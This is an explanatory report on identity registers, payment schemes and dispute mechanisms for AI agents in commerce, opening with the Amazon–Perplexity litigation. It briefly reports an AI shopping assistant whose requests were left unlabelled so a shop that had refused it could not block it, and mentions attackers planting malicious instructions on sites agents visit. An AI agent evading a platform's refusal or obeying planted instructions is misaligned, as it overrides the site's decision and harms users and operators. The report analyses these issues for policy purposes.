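An agent has little reason to identify itself to a shop that will then turn it away. Perplexity, an AI company, was in this position with Amazon. Its Comet browser contains an assistant that can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

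The case raised the question of whose permission an agent needs. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. NDTV Profit's *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* reports that she ordered Perplexity to stop and to destroy its copies of Amazon's data while the case continued.

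On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned that order. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls the decision the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents may legally use online platforms for their users. The judges focused on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives directions for the next step, according to the opinion, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The anti-hacking law applies to whoever accesses a computer without permission. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court took this to mean the person who enters the system, in this case the customer, who used the assistant as a tool.

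The ruling therefore left open whether a shopping agent must identify itself and whether it must leave when a site refuses it. The judges ruled only on the facts then before them and set no broader rule for agents, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. An agent that connects to a shop directly from its operator's servers, rather than through the customer's browser, might fare worse under the same reasoning.

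On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (FindLaw, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then changed its approach. On the evening of 20 September it started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. The next day it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, observes that both moves rely more on contract law than on hacking law. Customers accept Amazon's conditions of use when they open an account, and Amazon maintains that an unauthorised agent breaks those conditions.

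On 20 November the judge indicated that at least one claim in Amazon's amended suit, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable, as Eslinger reported in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (2026). The latest ruling, made by 1 December, trimmed the suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026). Amazon still has to prove those claims.

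Both sides have reasonable arguments. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Meta says that Muse can use people's passwords without seeing them. Amazon also has a commercial reason to refuse agents, because it earned 68.6 billion dollars from advertising in 2025 and agents don't look at advertisements. If a site may refuse every agent for commercial reasons, agents will have more reason to pose as ordinary customers and show no credentials. A site that wants agents to identify themselves probably has to let at least some of them buy.

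### What a valid credential can't settle

A credential proves that an agent has permission to act, but it doesn't prove good conduct. The wholesaler can authorise its agent to sell pumps that the wholesaler doesn't have, and the repair firm would still find that every signature was valid. *The infrastructure that makes agent-compatible public services possible* (Liivak, 2026) gives an example without deceit, in which a citizen's agent has a valid mandate and the right credentials but applies for a benefit that the citizen isn't eligible for.

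The proof of permission is only as reliable as the organisation that issued it. Suppose 1,000 honest wholesalers and 100 fraudsters apply for credentials, and that each honest wholesaler with credentials sends the repair firm one offer while each fraudster with credentials sends twenty. A careful issuer accepts all the honest wholesalers but only 10 of the fraudsters, so honest wholesalers account for 1,000 of 1,200 offers, or 83%. That is above the 77% needed for paying 1,000 dollars in advance to make sense. A careless issuer that verifies only an email address accepts all 100 fraudsters, and the honest share drops to 1,000 of 3,000 offers, or 33%.

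The signatures are valid in both cases, so the repair firm can't detect the difference by checking them more thoroughly. If it accepts credentials from both issuers, fraudsters will apply to the careless one. To decide which issuers to trust, the firm needs to know how they check applicants and whether they withdraw credentials from those who cheat.

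## Registers that link an agent to a responsible person

If the pumps never arrive, the repair firm can sue the wholesaler for its 1,000 dollars, but it needs to know who the wholesaler is and where to send the court papers. A *register* is a maintained record that links an agent's identifier to facts about the agent, such as its principal. The ERC-8004 registry leads only to an anonymous wallet. Several researchers and two governments want registers that lead to a person or company a court can reach.

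### Why a lawsuit needs a name and an address

Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the workshop proposal for agent identifiers, makes the legal case for registration in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026). She argues that debates about AI focus on what the rules should be and neglect the institutions that rules depend on. Registration is one of the oldest of these institutions. States made people, land and companies identifiable to officials by giving them official names and register entries. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames in the fourth century BC, and European jurisdictions followed about a thousand years later.

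Companies are the closest precedent for agents. A company that does business in a US state has to file an address and name someone who will accept legal papers. A cheated customer can look up this record and sue without tracking down the shareholders. Without the record, the company's contracts would be worth much less to customers, because a court can't enforce a contract against a party that nobody can find.

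Hadfield applies this to a test that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed, in which an agent must turn 100,000 dollars into a million on a retail website within a few months. The agent would have to sign supply contracts, arrange warehousing, set prices and perhaps hire people. Saying that the user who launched it is responsible for all this doesn't help a supplier who can't find out who the user is.

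Her argument applies whether a legislature holds the user liable, or the model's developer, or the agent itself through something like an A-corp. In each case the injured party needs a record that leads to the right defendant.

Hadfield would enforce registration through the people who deal with agents. Employers already face penalties for hiring someone without checking that the person may work in the country, as do banks for opening an account for an unregistered business. Under a similar law, the repair firm could face a penalty for buying from an unregistered agent. Unregistered agents would then run out of customers, so officials wouldn't have to find every one. Officials could also revoke the registration of an agent that broke the rules. Hadfield calls this a form of off-switch, though it would stop only the agent's trade and the software could keep running.

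### The pump sale with a pseudonymous register

The workshop design from Hadfield and colleagues could start without a new law or a new government body. Its identifiers, which hide the legal person behind an agent, are *pairwise pseudonymous*. "Pairwise" is a term from login systems, where each website gets a different identifier for the same user. The pump sale would go like this:

1. The wholesaler applies to a register run by a third party, which has to establish that the company exists and that the agent belongs to it.
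2. The register issues an identifier that means nothing by itself. It also stores the agent's profile.
3. The sales agent includes the identifier in its offer.
4. The repair firm decides how much to check. It can ignore the identifier, ask the register whether it is valid, or ask for parts of the profile, such as whether the agent may sell pumps at 25 dollars each.
5. The pumps don't arrive. The firm goes through a legal process, and the neutral party that holds the wholesaler's details discloses them.
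6. The firm sues the wholesaler.

The register makes fraudsters less likely to apply and gives a cheated buyer somebody to pursue. Suppose a claim against a named seller costs 200 dollars and recovers the full 1,000 dollars 60% of the time. The buyer can then expect to recover 400 dollars after a fraud, net of the claim's cost, so it risks 600 dollars to gain 300. Paying in advance makes sense if the chance that the seller is honest is above 67%, compared with 77% without the register.

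Nobody would spend 200 dollars on a claim over a ten-dollar purchase, so only the register's initial check is useful for purchases that small. Hadfield and colleagues therefore want stricter requirements for more consequential actions, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials.

### What the pseudonym hides

Any such register collects information that somebody could misuse. Chan and colleagues warn that losing anonymity can expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. Attackers who obtained the activity logs for an identifier could pick out valuable targets, see which websites an agent uses, and plant malicious instructions there. Chan and colleagues conclude that linking agents to legal identities may not suit every application.

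Hadfield and colleagues reply that a register should collect little data, set clear rules on who may use it, and leave the sensitive part with a neutral party until a legal process requires disclosure. This protects the wholesaler from curious customers, but less so from a leak or a government that can demand the whole file.

What counts as due process also matters a lot. If a complaint is enough, a competitor could place a small order, claim that it never arrived and learn who is behind the seller. If disclosure requires a judgment against the seller, the buyer can hardly get one without knowing whom to sue. Chan and colleagues compare the neutral party to an internet provider that hands over a customer's details in a criminal investigation, but leave open who should be able to request disclosure and under what conditions.

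Pairwise identifiers also make reputation harder to use. If a seller shows every buyer a different number, fifty cheated buyers can't tell that they dealt with the same company. Only the register could combine their complaints. It might show buyers how many proven complaints a seller has without naming the seller. But somebody would then have to decide which complaints were proven, and the register would be close to running a reputation score.

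### An instance, a legal object or a chip

Chan and colleagues propose an agent ID that identifies a single instance of an agent and can carry certificates and, where appropriate, a link to a legal identity. Such IDs would help when an agent splits a harmful task among several helpers, because each helper's ID could link to the agent that created it. A login token can't do this because it works with only one service.

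In *Agents, Inc* (2026), Werbach treats registration as an act that creates something new in law, much as filing papers creates a company. He proposes three tiers:

- Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration gives it defined legal attributes and certain legal protections.
- Full registration also requires a bond and a contract for settling disputes, written so that both people and software can read it.

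The register would run on a blockchain. Werbach draws on company law, in which limited liability encourages people to register and courts can still hold the owners liable in cases of abuse. He expects the records to make insurance for agents possible, and the insurance market to keep the system going without a government mandate. Government would probably still be involved, though, because a seller can't limit what it owes to a stranger unless the law recognises the limit.

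A third design, described in *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), identifies a piece of hardware. The paper is a draft submitted to the IETF, which individuals can do themselves, and it has no formal standing. In the design's two strongest tiers, each identity needs its own device, either a security chip in a computer or a separate security token. The manufacturer has certified a key inside the device, so a registrar can check that the device is genuine. The register then stores the device's fingerprint and never accepts that device for another identity.

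Competing registrars would enrol the agents, but a single operator would keep the worldwide register, because with several independent registers someone could use the same chip to get an identity from each.

At 50 dollars a token, the 1,000 fake traders in the earlier example would cost 50,000 dollars. The scheme does less to stop a seller from starting again under one new name. It raises the cost of restarting from 100 to 150 dollars, which raises the volume at which cheating pays from 222 to 333 dollars, still far below the price of the pumps.

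Drake's register also doesn't identify a responsible person. Its records must leave out the operator's contact details, and an agent can join without a human operator. The repair firm could find out which identity had cheated it and still have nobody to sue, unless a registrar or some other service had separately recorded who was responsible.

Drake and Hadfield also disagree about revocation. Nobody in Drake's system may erase or revoke an identity, because he wants the register to record only who an agent is and other people to judge its conduct. An operator therefore can't use the register to shut down a business it dislikes, and a cheat's identifier stays on file permanently. But the register can't be used to penalize misconduct directly, whereas in Hadfield's scheme the threat of removal is one of the main reasons to behave well.

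| Design | What the record holds | Who runs it | What staying out costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues | A pseudonymous identifier, a hidden link to a legal person, and a profile | Third-party registers | Counterparties may refuse riskier deals |
| Chan and colleagues | An identifier for one instance, with optional certificates and legal identity | Left open; an intermediary could hold identities | Counterparties and platforms may refuse to deal |
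| Werbach | An identifier; in higher tiers, legal attributes, a bond and a dispute contract | A decentralised blockchain register | The agent goes without the legal protections |
| Drake | A permanent identifier and the history of its devices | One operator with competing registrars | Buyers may insist on a hardware-backed identity |

None of these four designs includes a fine for not joining. Hadfield's own proposal for a public register does include penalties, but they fall on counterparties that fail to check.

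### China's identity codes

China has begun issuing codes to agents. In June 2026 it released GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven official documents on how agents from different makers identify, find and work with one another. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026), a registration service verifies an agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a unique code and issues its credentials. The service can later suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration. Agents are supposed to authenticate each other before they interact.

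*China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that organisers of a July conference in Beijing issued more than 2,000 codes to agents in key industries. The unverified ERC-8004 registry has over a million entries.

The series, which news reports call a national standard, consists of seven voluntary guidance documents, so operating an agent without a code isn't in itself illegal. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that the standards authority plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory after trials with pilot users. Foreign companies might then need a Chinese code for every agent they operate in China. China's digital plan for 2026 to 2030 also calls for standards on agent identifiers, but as Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI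 agents into the digital identity rulebook* points out, it doesn't yet prescribe how to authenticate agents or establish their authority to act for users.

The Chinese scheme would let a buyer verify which agent made an offer, and revocation could work as Hadfield's off-switch. The ministry's explanation doesn't cover who has to pay when a registered agent cheats.

### Estonia's codes for people's machines

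Estonia has decided to introduce "AI ID codes" but has not yet placed anyone under any obligation. Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed an advisory board's proposal for the codes on 17 June 2026. The Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) describes the aim as letting AI act for people, companies or organisations within defined limits that others can verify and audit. A code might allow an agent to view data but not change it, or to make payments up to a certain amount, according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*. Michal gave no starting date and didn't explain who would be liable for an agent's mistakes (Bug.hr's *Estonija prva u svijetu uvodi digitalni ID za AI agente*).

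*Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) describes the design under discussion, as a personal account and not as government policy. Every Estonian resident has a personal code that banks, pharmacies and state registers all use. An accountant who files a company's taxes logs in under her own code, with the limited rights the company has granted her. A bookkeeping agent has no code, so it has to act as the user, and the tax office can't tell the difference. Under the plan, a person could request a second code for machines to use. These codes would come from a separate series, perhaps beginning with 9, and a separate register would link each one to its owner.

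The second code would cover all the agents a person uses, however often the software changed. Ilves credits the reasoning to another Estonian, Taavi Kotka, who points out that someone might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on any given day. China instead gives each agent its own code. If the wholesaler ran ten agents under one Estonian code, the repair firm couldn't tell from the code which of them had made the offer, but it would know whose agent it was, which is more useful for recovering 1,000 dollars.

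Estonia's view of privacy also differs from the workshop's. The personal code isn't secret and appears on invoices and class lists. Knowing someone's code isn't enough to impersonate them, because that also takes their identity card or app and a passcode. But any two organisations that hold a person's code can use it to match their records, which pairwise identifiers are meant to prevent.

### Registers owned by companies

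Private firms are already building registers. In April 2026 the credit bureau Experian launched Agent Trust, which links an agent to a verified consumer, issues a token for each transaction, and keeps a registry that continuously scores agents on their behaviour. Cloudflare and other network companies can check the token before a request reaches the shop. TheCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau* objects that a firm whose agent loses points can't inspect the formula or appeal. It took about fifty years and several laws to put limits on the credit bureaus that score people. The author has a commercial interest in this argument because his company wants to supply some of what he finds missing, but the lack of an appeal would still be a serious problem for a small seller.

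He accepts that agents need verification and that Experian has solved a real part of the problem. As an alternative, he suggests signed credentials that a buyer can check without contacting the register, a published method, and a public log of every downgrade. Someone independent would still have to rule on disputes.

Competition between registers is another possible remedy for wrongful rejection, since a seller rejected by one could apply to another. Drake's design allows something like this, because an agent can change registrars and keep its identifier. But a second register that accepts wrongly rejected sellers will also attract sellers the first was right to reject. An appeal can correct mistakes without readmitting the sellers who were rightly rejected.

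Hadfield also argues that a private register can govern only its own members and the parties to a transaction. The repair firm can require sellers to belong to a particular register, but the owner of a website that an agent breaks into has no chance to set such a condition. Hadfield therefore thinks private schemes can't replace public registration.

### People who will not register

Anyone can download an openly available model and build an agent with it, and a person who plans a fraud has good reason not to register. Hadfield and colleagues add that an agent might have no human principal and run on computers that nobody monitors closely. Proponents answer that a register can work without containing every agent, as long as counterparties refuse to deal with unregistered ones.

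Whether they will depends on how many honest sellers have registered. Suppose 1,000 honest sellers and 100 fraudsters each make the repair firm one offer, and 10 of the fraudsters manage to register.

| Honest sellers registered | Unregistered offers: honest | Unregistered offers: fraudulent | Share honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | 90 | 82% |
| 900 | 100 | 90 | 53% |

In the first case, the firm can still pay unregistered sellers in advance, because 82% is above its threshold of 77%. In the second case, it should refuse them. A voluntary register may therefore put little pressure on anyone at first. Once most honest sellers have joined, the pressure is strong, but it also falls on the 100 honest sellers who haven't.

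Many of those would probably be small. A 60-dollar registration fee is trivial for a wholesaler but a real cost for someone who sells five restored coffee machines a year. Hadfield and colleagues' tiered checks ease this burden, since buyers can skip them when little is at stake. Drake lets agents without special hardware join at a lower tier and doesn't charge for the basic identifier. How the register defines an entry may matter more than the fee. A firm that starts fifty short-lived agents a day would need fifty entries if each instance required its own, but only one under the Estonian plan.

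A service that turns away unregistered agents must also be able to recognize them as agents, which is hard when they work in the user's own browser. Chan and colleagues add that a service that also deals with ordinary software can't demand an ID from every program, because ordinary programs don't have one. The service could test visitors, but then people would have to keep proving that they are human, a drawback that Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge.

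These gaps matter less for sales like the pump offer. The seller has to persuade the buyer to send 1,000 dollars, so the buyer can demand a registration before paying, whether the seller is a person or a program.

### Registrations for hire

A fraudster could also get hold of somebody else's registration. Chan and colleagues note that thieves can steal IDs. Drake's hardware makes this harder because thieves can't easily copy a key out of a security chip, but the hardware doesn't stop an owner from handing over the token. A fraudster might pay a student 200 dollars to register an agent and pass on control. After the fraud, the register would lead the repair firm to the student's real address, but the student knows nothing about pumps and can't repay 1,000 dollars.

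Strict liability for the registered person, one of the rules Hadfield considers, would make lending a name riskier. If the agent is likely to cause 50,000 dollars of claims, nobody with 50,000 dollars to lose should lend their name for 200 dollars. Someone with no savings might, since a court could take little from them. The register could limit how many agents one person may answer for, but a fraudster could get around the limit by recruiting more students.

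A register's operator may also be careless. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, apparently because the certificate most attracted sites with something to hide. Chan and colleagues suggest outside oversight of certifiers and requiring them to disclose how they check.

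Better checks would confirm that the student exists and agreed to register, but they wouldn't give the student the money to pay a claim. Hadfield accepts that agents able to own property and be sued would need assets or insurance to pay claims against them, and Werbach requires a bond for full registration. Without similar backing for an ordinary registration, the repair firm may win its case and still be 1,000 dollars short.

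## Deposits, escrow, payment networks and arbitration

A court can't collect 1,000 dollars from a seller that has nothing. Several arrangements deal with this by bringing in a third party before the sale to hold money, limit how much changes hands or reverse the payment later. The repair firm and the wholesaler then don't have to trust each other as much, but they have to trust the third party.

### Deposits and where the money goes

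In the pump sale, a stake above 800 dollars removes the gain from cheating, provided the seller loses it after every fraud.

The repair firm's loss depends on where the forfeited money goes. The model by Gatta and colleagues includes no payment to the victim. The firm is still 1,000 dollars short if the marketplace destroys the 800 dollars, but loses only 200 if it receives them. However, paying the buyer would let a dishonest one receive the pumps, deny it and collect 800 dollars as well. Destroying the stake removes that temptation but leaves an honest victim with little reason to report the fraud.

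At 6% annual interest, locking up 800 dollars for 30 days costs an honest seller about 4 dollars. A seller with fifty open orders would have to lock up 40,000 dollars. Gatta and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce this cost. The marketplace could invest the deposits and pass on the returns, or it could accept digital tokens that are hard to sell, since the seller gives up less by locking them up. The second idea seems weaker, because a seller who can't do much with a token also has less to fear from losing it.

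### Escrow under ERC-8183

Escrow puts the buyer's money in the middle instead of the seller's. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard escrow contract for jobs between agents on Ethereum. The standard is still a draft. The pump sale would go like this:

1. The repair firm creates a job with a description of the order, an expiry date and the name of an evaluator, who will judge the work.
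2. The two sides settle on 1,000 dollars, and the firm pays it into the contract.
3. The wholesaler ships the pumps and submits a reference to its evidence, such as the courier's receipt.
4. The evaluator approves the work, and the contract pays the wholesaler. Or the evaluator rejects it, and the contract refunds the firm.
5. If the evaluator hasn't decided by the expiry date, anyone can trigger a refund to the firm.

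If the wholesaler sends nothing, the firm gets its 1,000 dollars back and has lost only time. The wholesaler now risks giving away pumps that cost it 800 dollars, because the refund still goes to the firm if the pumps arrive but the evaluator is slow.

The firm can name itself as evaluator, which would let it keep the pumps, reject the delivery and take its money back. A commenter in the forum discussion of *ERC-8183* asked why a satisfied buyer can't simply release the payment, which would be faster and more private when there is no dispute. Under the draft, a buyer can do this only as the evaluator, who can also reject the delivery.

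An independent evaluator avoids this conflict of interest, but the outcome then depends on its judgment. Suppose it recognises a failed delivery nine times out of ten. The firm loses 1,000 dollars in one fraud out of ten, or 100 dollars per fraud on average. Buying then makes sense if the seller is more than 25% likely to be honest (100/400), compared with 77% for payment in advance. The wholesaler also needs the evaluator to be accurate, because it earns 200 dollars if the evaluator approves a good delivery and loses 800 if the evaluator wrongly rejects it. It should therefore avoid an evaluator that rejects more than one good delivery in five.

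Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can decide however it likes and that the contract offers no appeal. For valuable jobs, they recommend choosing evaluators by reputation or requiring them to deposit a stake, but either approach requires somebody to judge the evaluator. A program can replace the evaluator only for work that software can check, which excludes the delivery of a parcel of pumps.

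An evaluator's fee can also bias its decisions. In the example code published with the standard, the evaluator can receive a percentage of the payment, but only when it approves the work. This gives it a reason to approve even worthless work. A flat fee for either decision would remove this bias.

The same code lets an administrator replace the program and change the fees after the buyer has paid, up to the whole amount in escrow. A marketplace could follow the standard without giving an administrator these powers, so a seller should check which version the marketplace uses.

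Crapis and colleagues also recommend turning completed jobs into ratings on the ERC-8004 registry. This would tie ratings to payments, but faking a sale would still cost only the fee, since one party could act as buyer, seller and evaluator. *ERC-8183 Agentic Commerce*, the documentation for one version of the contract, lists a fee of 1% of each completed job.

### Limiting payment by who trusts whom

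*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a payment network that limits how much buyers can lose to cheats, however many false identities the cheats create. One-way links connect the agents, and each link has a capacity in money that represents how far one agent trusts another. A buyer can pay a seller only if chains of links between them have enough spare capacity to cover the amount.

Suppose the repair firm has a 600-dollar link to a tool dealer and another 600-dollar link to a coffee supplier. The dealer and the supplier each have a 500-dollar link to the wholesaler. The firm's payment of 1,000 dollars can then go through, with each chain supporting half. The contract reserves 500 dollars of capacity on each of the four links, so that no other payment can use it, and sends the money straight to the wholesaler. The dealer and the coffee supplier neither pay nor receive anything.

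The firm then reports how the purchase went. After good feedback, the contract frees the capacity and creates a direct link worth 1,000 dollars from the firm to the wholesaler. Neutral feedback only frees the capacity. After bad feedback, the reserved 500 dollars disappears from each link for good, so the wholesaler can't use those chains to reach another buyer. But the firm still bears the whole loss.

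The guarantee covers all honest agents together:

total at risk at any moment ≤ total capacity of the links from honest agents to dishonest ones.

Unlike a score that everyone shares, a payment network limits how much honest agents can have at risk. If two links worth 10 dollars each lead from honest agents to a group of cheats, the limit is 20 dollars. The cheats can add 10,000 false identities and give one another links worth millions without raising that limit, because any payment from outside still has to cross one of the two original links.

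The proof assumes that the blockchain is secure and that buyers give feedback before a deadline. It also requires some agents that are honest from the start, called TrustRoots, to supply the first links. An unknown seller can buy a link from a TrustRoot for a nonrefundable fee equal to the link's capacity. If our wholesaler has no links, it must pay 1,000 dollars before it can accept the pump order. At a profit of 200 dollars a sale, it needs five sales to recover the fee. A cheat that pays the same fee and steals 1,000 dollars gains nothing.

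A patient cheat can do much better. Suppose it makes five honest sales of 1,000 dollars each to different buyers, which pays off the entry fee. Each buyer then has a direct link to it worth 1,000 dollars, so with the TrustRoot's link it has 6,000 dollars of capacity to exploit. False identities no longer help, but a good record still makes fraud more tempting, as in Gatta and colleagues' model.

As Zhang and colleagues point out, the guarantee also limits buyers' losses at any one moment but not over time. If the wholesaler promises delivery in three weeks and the feedback deadline is two weeks away, the firm won't discover the fraud before the deadline. The contract treats the firm's silence as neutral and frees the capacity, so the wholesaler can cheat the next buyer. In ERC-8183, by contrast, silence sends the money back to the buyer.

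A malicious buyer might misuse the system too, by paying honest sellers and then leaving false complaints to destroy other agents' links. Zhang and colleagues prove that the damage can't exceed the buyer's total payments to honest agents, multiplied by one less than the maximum number of links in a chain. If chains can have up to six links, payments of 1,000 dollars can destroy at most 5,000 dollars of capacity. The attack may cost less than 1,000 dollars, though, because the buyer may get something useful or a refund. A buyer can also tie up capacity by making a payment and saying nothing until the deadline.

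### What the AgentValve tests found

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype of AgentValve on a private copy of Ethereum's software, partly with a trust network they derived from real transactions between January and August 2026. They compared it with two policies that let buyers pay more to sellers with more good feedback or more reported sales. With 10,000 false identities, both policies authorised 10,000 times as much as they did with one, while AgentValve stayed at its limit. This result follows almost directly from the three rules, so the test mainly confirms that the program matches the proof.

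The results for honest buyers are less encouraging. The network had only 1,055 agents and 1,628 links, with a median capacity of about 12 dollars. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments of at most that amount. Even with the loosest limits on the number and length of chains, only half went through, and 44 couldn't have gone through by any route. In a simulated network of 8,192 agents with more links, nearly every payment succeeded. An order for 1,000 dollars of pumps would therefore need a much denser network than the one in the data.

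At the Ethereum prices used in the study, a payment over one direct link costs between 4 and 21 cents. A payment over the most complicated route tested, with eight separate chains of eight links each, costs between about 67 cents and $3.36. Most buyers would pay the lower price, because 87% of the transfers in the real data were between parties that had dealt before, but strangers would tend to pay more.

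### Cards and stablecoins

If the repair firm pays by card and the pumps never arrive, it can ask the bank that issued the card to reverse the charge. The seller's bank returns the money and tries to collect it from the seller. If the seller has emptied its account, the seller's bank normally bears the loss, much as medieval Florence had to answer for its merchants in London. The bank therefore has good reason to check sellers before letting them accept cards, and to hold back part of a risky seller's income.

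Card networks and technology companies are adapting payments for agents. According to *Agent Legal Context*, an early draft by promoters of a standard for legal terms, Visa's and Mastercard's schemes verify agents and their authorisation, while the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles checkout and lets a person delegate payment to an agent but leaves dispute resolution to others. The promoters had an interest in finding such a gap, and it may be smaller in practice, because a purchase through AP2 can still be paid for by card, with the usual right to dispute the payment.

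Proof of what the user intended can settle only some disputes. If the firm signed a permission to spend 1,000 dollars on pumps, the seller can show that the agent kept within its limits. It would then be hard for the firm to get out of the purchase just because its agent chose badly. But the permission doesn't show whether the pumps arrived, so the bank needs other evidence, such as the courier's delivery record.

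With x402, the buyer's agent pays in dollar-valued digital coins, or *stablecoins*. Coinbase, the company behind x402, counted over 160 million payments by agents in the year before June 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. *Agent Legal Context* lists identity, binding terms and enforcement among the things x402 leaves to others. No card-issuing bank is involved, so once the payment has settled, the repair firm bears the whole loss if the wholesaler refuses a refund.

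This may be acceptable when an agent pays a few cents for a web search, since any dispute would cost more than the search. For the pumps, the firm could combine the stablecoin with escrow. ERC-8183 has an optional extension for such payments, in which an agent signs its instructions and another service submits them to the blockchain.

### A record of the terms for an arbitrator

Some disputes concern what the two sides agreed, such as what counts as delivery. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that arranges private rulings on disputes, launched a standard for such cases in June 2026 with the software company Integra Ledger. The AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains how the standard attaches a *fingerprint* of the terms to the payment. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the terms, and any change to them produces a different code.

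Before paying, the firm's agent downloads the wholesaler's terms and checks them against the fingerprint in the offer. The payment record then includes the fingerprint, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If they later disagree, either can prove which version applied by recalculating the fingerprint from its own copy.

The firm gets this protection only if the wholesaler uses the optional parts. A preview version of Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires a company to publish only a link to its terms at a fixed web address. The fingerprint, signed acceptance and a method for resolving disputes are optional. Four Pillars, a blockchain research firm, says the protocol standardises where terms are placed and doesn't propose new technology.

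According to the American Arbitration Association (AAA), the record proves what the terms were but doesn't make them enforceable. The AAA's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* adds that the protocol doesn't solve model mistakes or questions about an agent's authority. Even a signed acceptance leaves open whether the agent had permission to accept, according to the preview site of the Legal Context Protocol. If the box arrived with bricks in it, the fingerprint wouldn't help establish who put them there.

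An arbitrator can consider that evidence, but the firm has to pay for the case and then collect. Suppose arbitration costs the firm 400 dollars and recovers the full 1,000 dollars 60% of the time. The firm then recovers an average of 200 dollars after costs, and paying in advance makes sense if the chance that the seller is honest is above 73%, only slightly below the 77% needed without arbitration. The fixed cost matters less for a larger order. The preview site of the Legal Context Protocol advertises that courts in over 170 countries can enforce AAA awards under an international treaty, but the firm still can't collect from a seller that has no money.

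Google, IBM, the stablecoin company Circle and the retailer Wayfair are among the protocol's founding contributors. The AAA's announcement gives no number of transactions or disputes, and a company can contribute to a standard without using it in its own sales. The AAA may gain business if sellers name it in their terms. *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (2025), a separate draft hosted by the standards body IETF, describes how software could automatically handle a dispute between agents.

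### Caps that loosen with a good record

Few firms need the same protection for every purchase. Under *graduated authority*, an unproven agent has a low spending or sales cap and needs human approval for important steps, and both restrictions ease as it builds a good record. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that no single level of oversight suits every task. Trust in an agent should match its real abilities, and irreversible actions, such as a financial trade, need stricter controls than drafting an email.

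The repair firm could buy at most 100 dollars of parts at a time from an unknown seller, with a person approving each order. After ten good orders, the limit might rise to 500 dollars without approval, and after thirty to 1,000 dollars. A written rule would set the limits and approval requirements for each level of seller reputation.

The first levels protect the firm well, because it can lose only 100 dollars per order. But a patient cheat can make money while it works up to the 1,000-dollar order. If the seller keeps 20% of each sale, it earns 200 dollars from ten honest orders of 100 dollars, and another 2,000 from the next twenty, at 500 dollars each. Faking the record might be faster. With an escrow fee of 1%, thirty fake sales of these sizes would cost 110 dollars, though this would work only if the firm counted the seller's sales to other buyers as well as its own purchases.

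So the top level needs a safeguard too. The firm could count only orders it placed itself, and use escrow for any order above $500, even with a seller it has used for years. It should probably also lower that limit after the seller's operator changes the agent's model.

Human approval adds a labor cost to each order. If a person who earns 30 dollars an hour spends ten minutes on each order, approval costs 5 dollars. This is half a percent of the pump order but half of a ten-dollar order. A firm with thousands of small orders may do better to accept a few losses than to check every order.

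### Who pays for the protection

The table shows the loss if the wholesaler accepts the order and sends nothing. Every row except the last shows the loss before anyone goes to court.

| Arrangement | Who bears the loss | Main cost when the seller is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Direct stablecoin payment | Buyer, 1,000 dollars | A small transaction fee |
| Stake of 800 dollars, paid to the buyer | Buyer, 200 dollars | The seller's money is locked up |
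| Escrow | Nobody, if the evaluator is right | A fee, and the seller waits for payment |
| AgentValve | Buyer, 1,000 dollars | A transaction fee, and an entry fee for unknown sellers |
| Card payment | Seller, or its bank if the seller is gone | Card fees |
| Recorded terms and arbitration | Buyer, until it wins and collects | Very little |

An honest seller needs capital under both escrow and a stake. With escrow, the wholesaler must pay 800 dollars for the pumps before it receives the firm's 1,000 dollars. With a stake, it receives the 1,000 dollars at once but needs 800 for the deposit and 800 for the pumps, so it has to find 600 dollars itself. A large wholesaler could easily cover either sum, but an honest person who restores coffee machines at home might have to turn the order down.

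The same people may have trouble with the other arrangements. Banks can refuse to process card payments for them because they have no sales history, and AgentValve charges them the most because they have no links. A marketplace could cover their first few small orders from its own funds and recover the cost through a fee on everybody. But it would then be an insurer and want to choose its sellers carefully, which brings back part of the problem.

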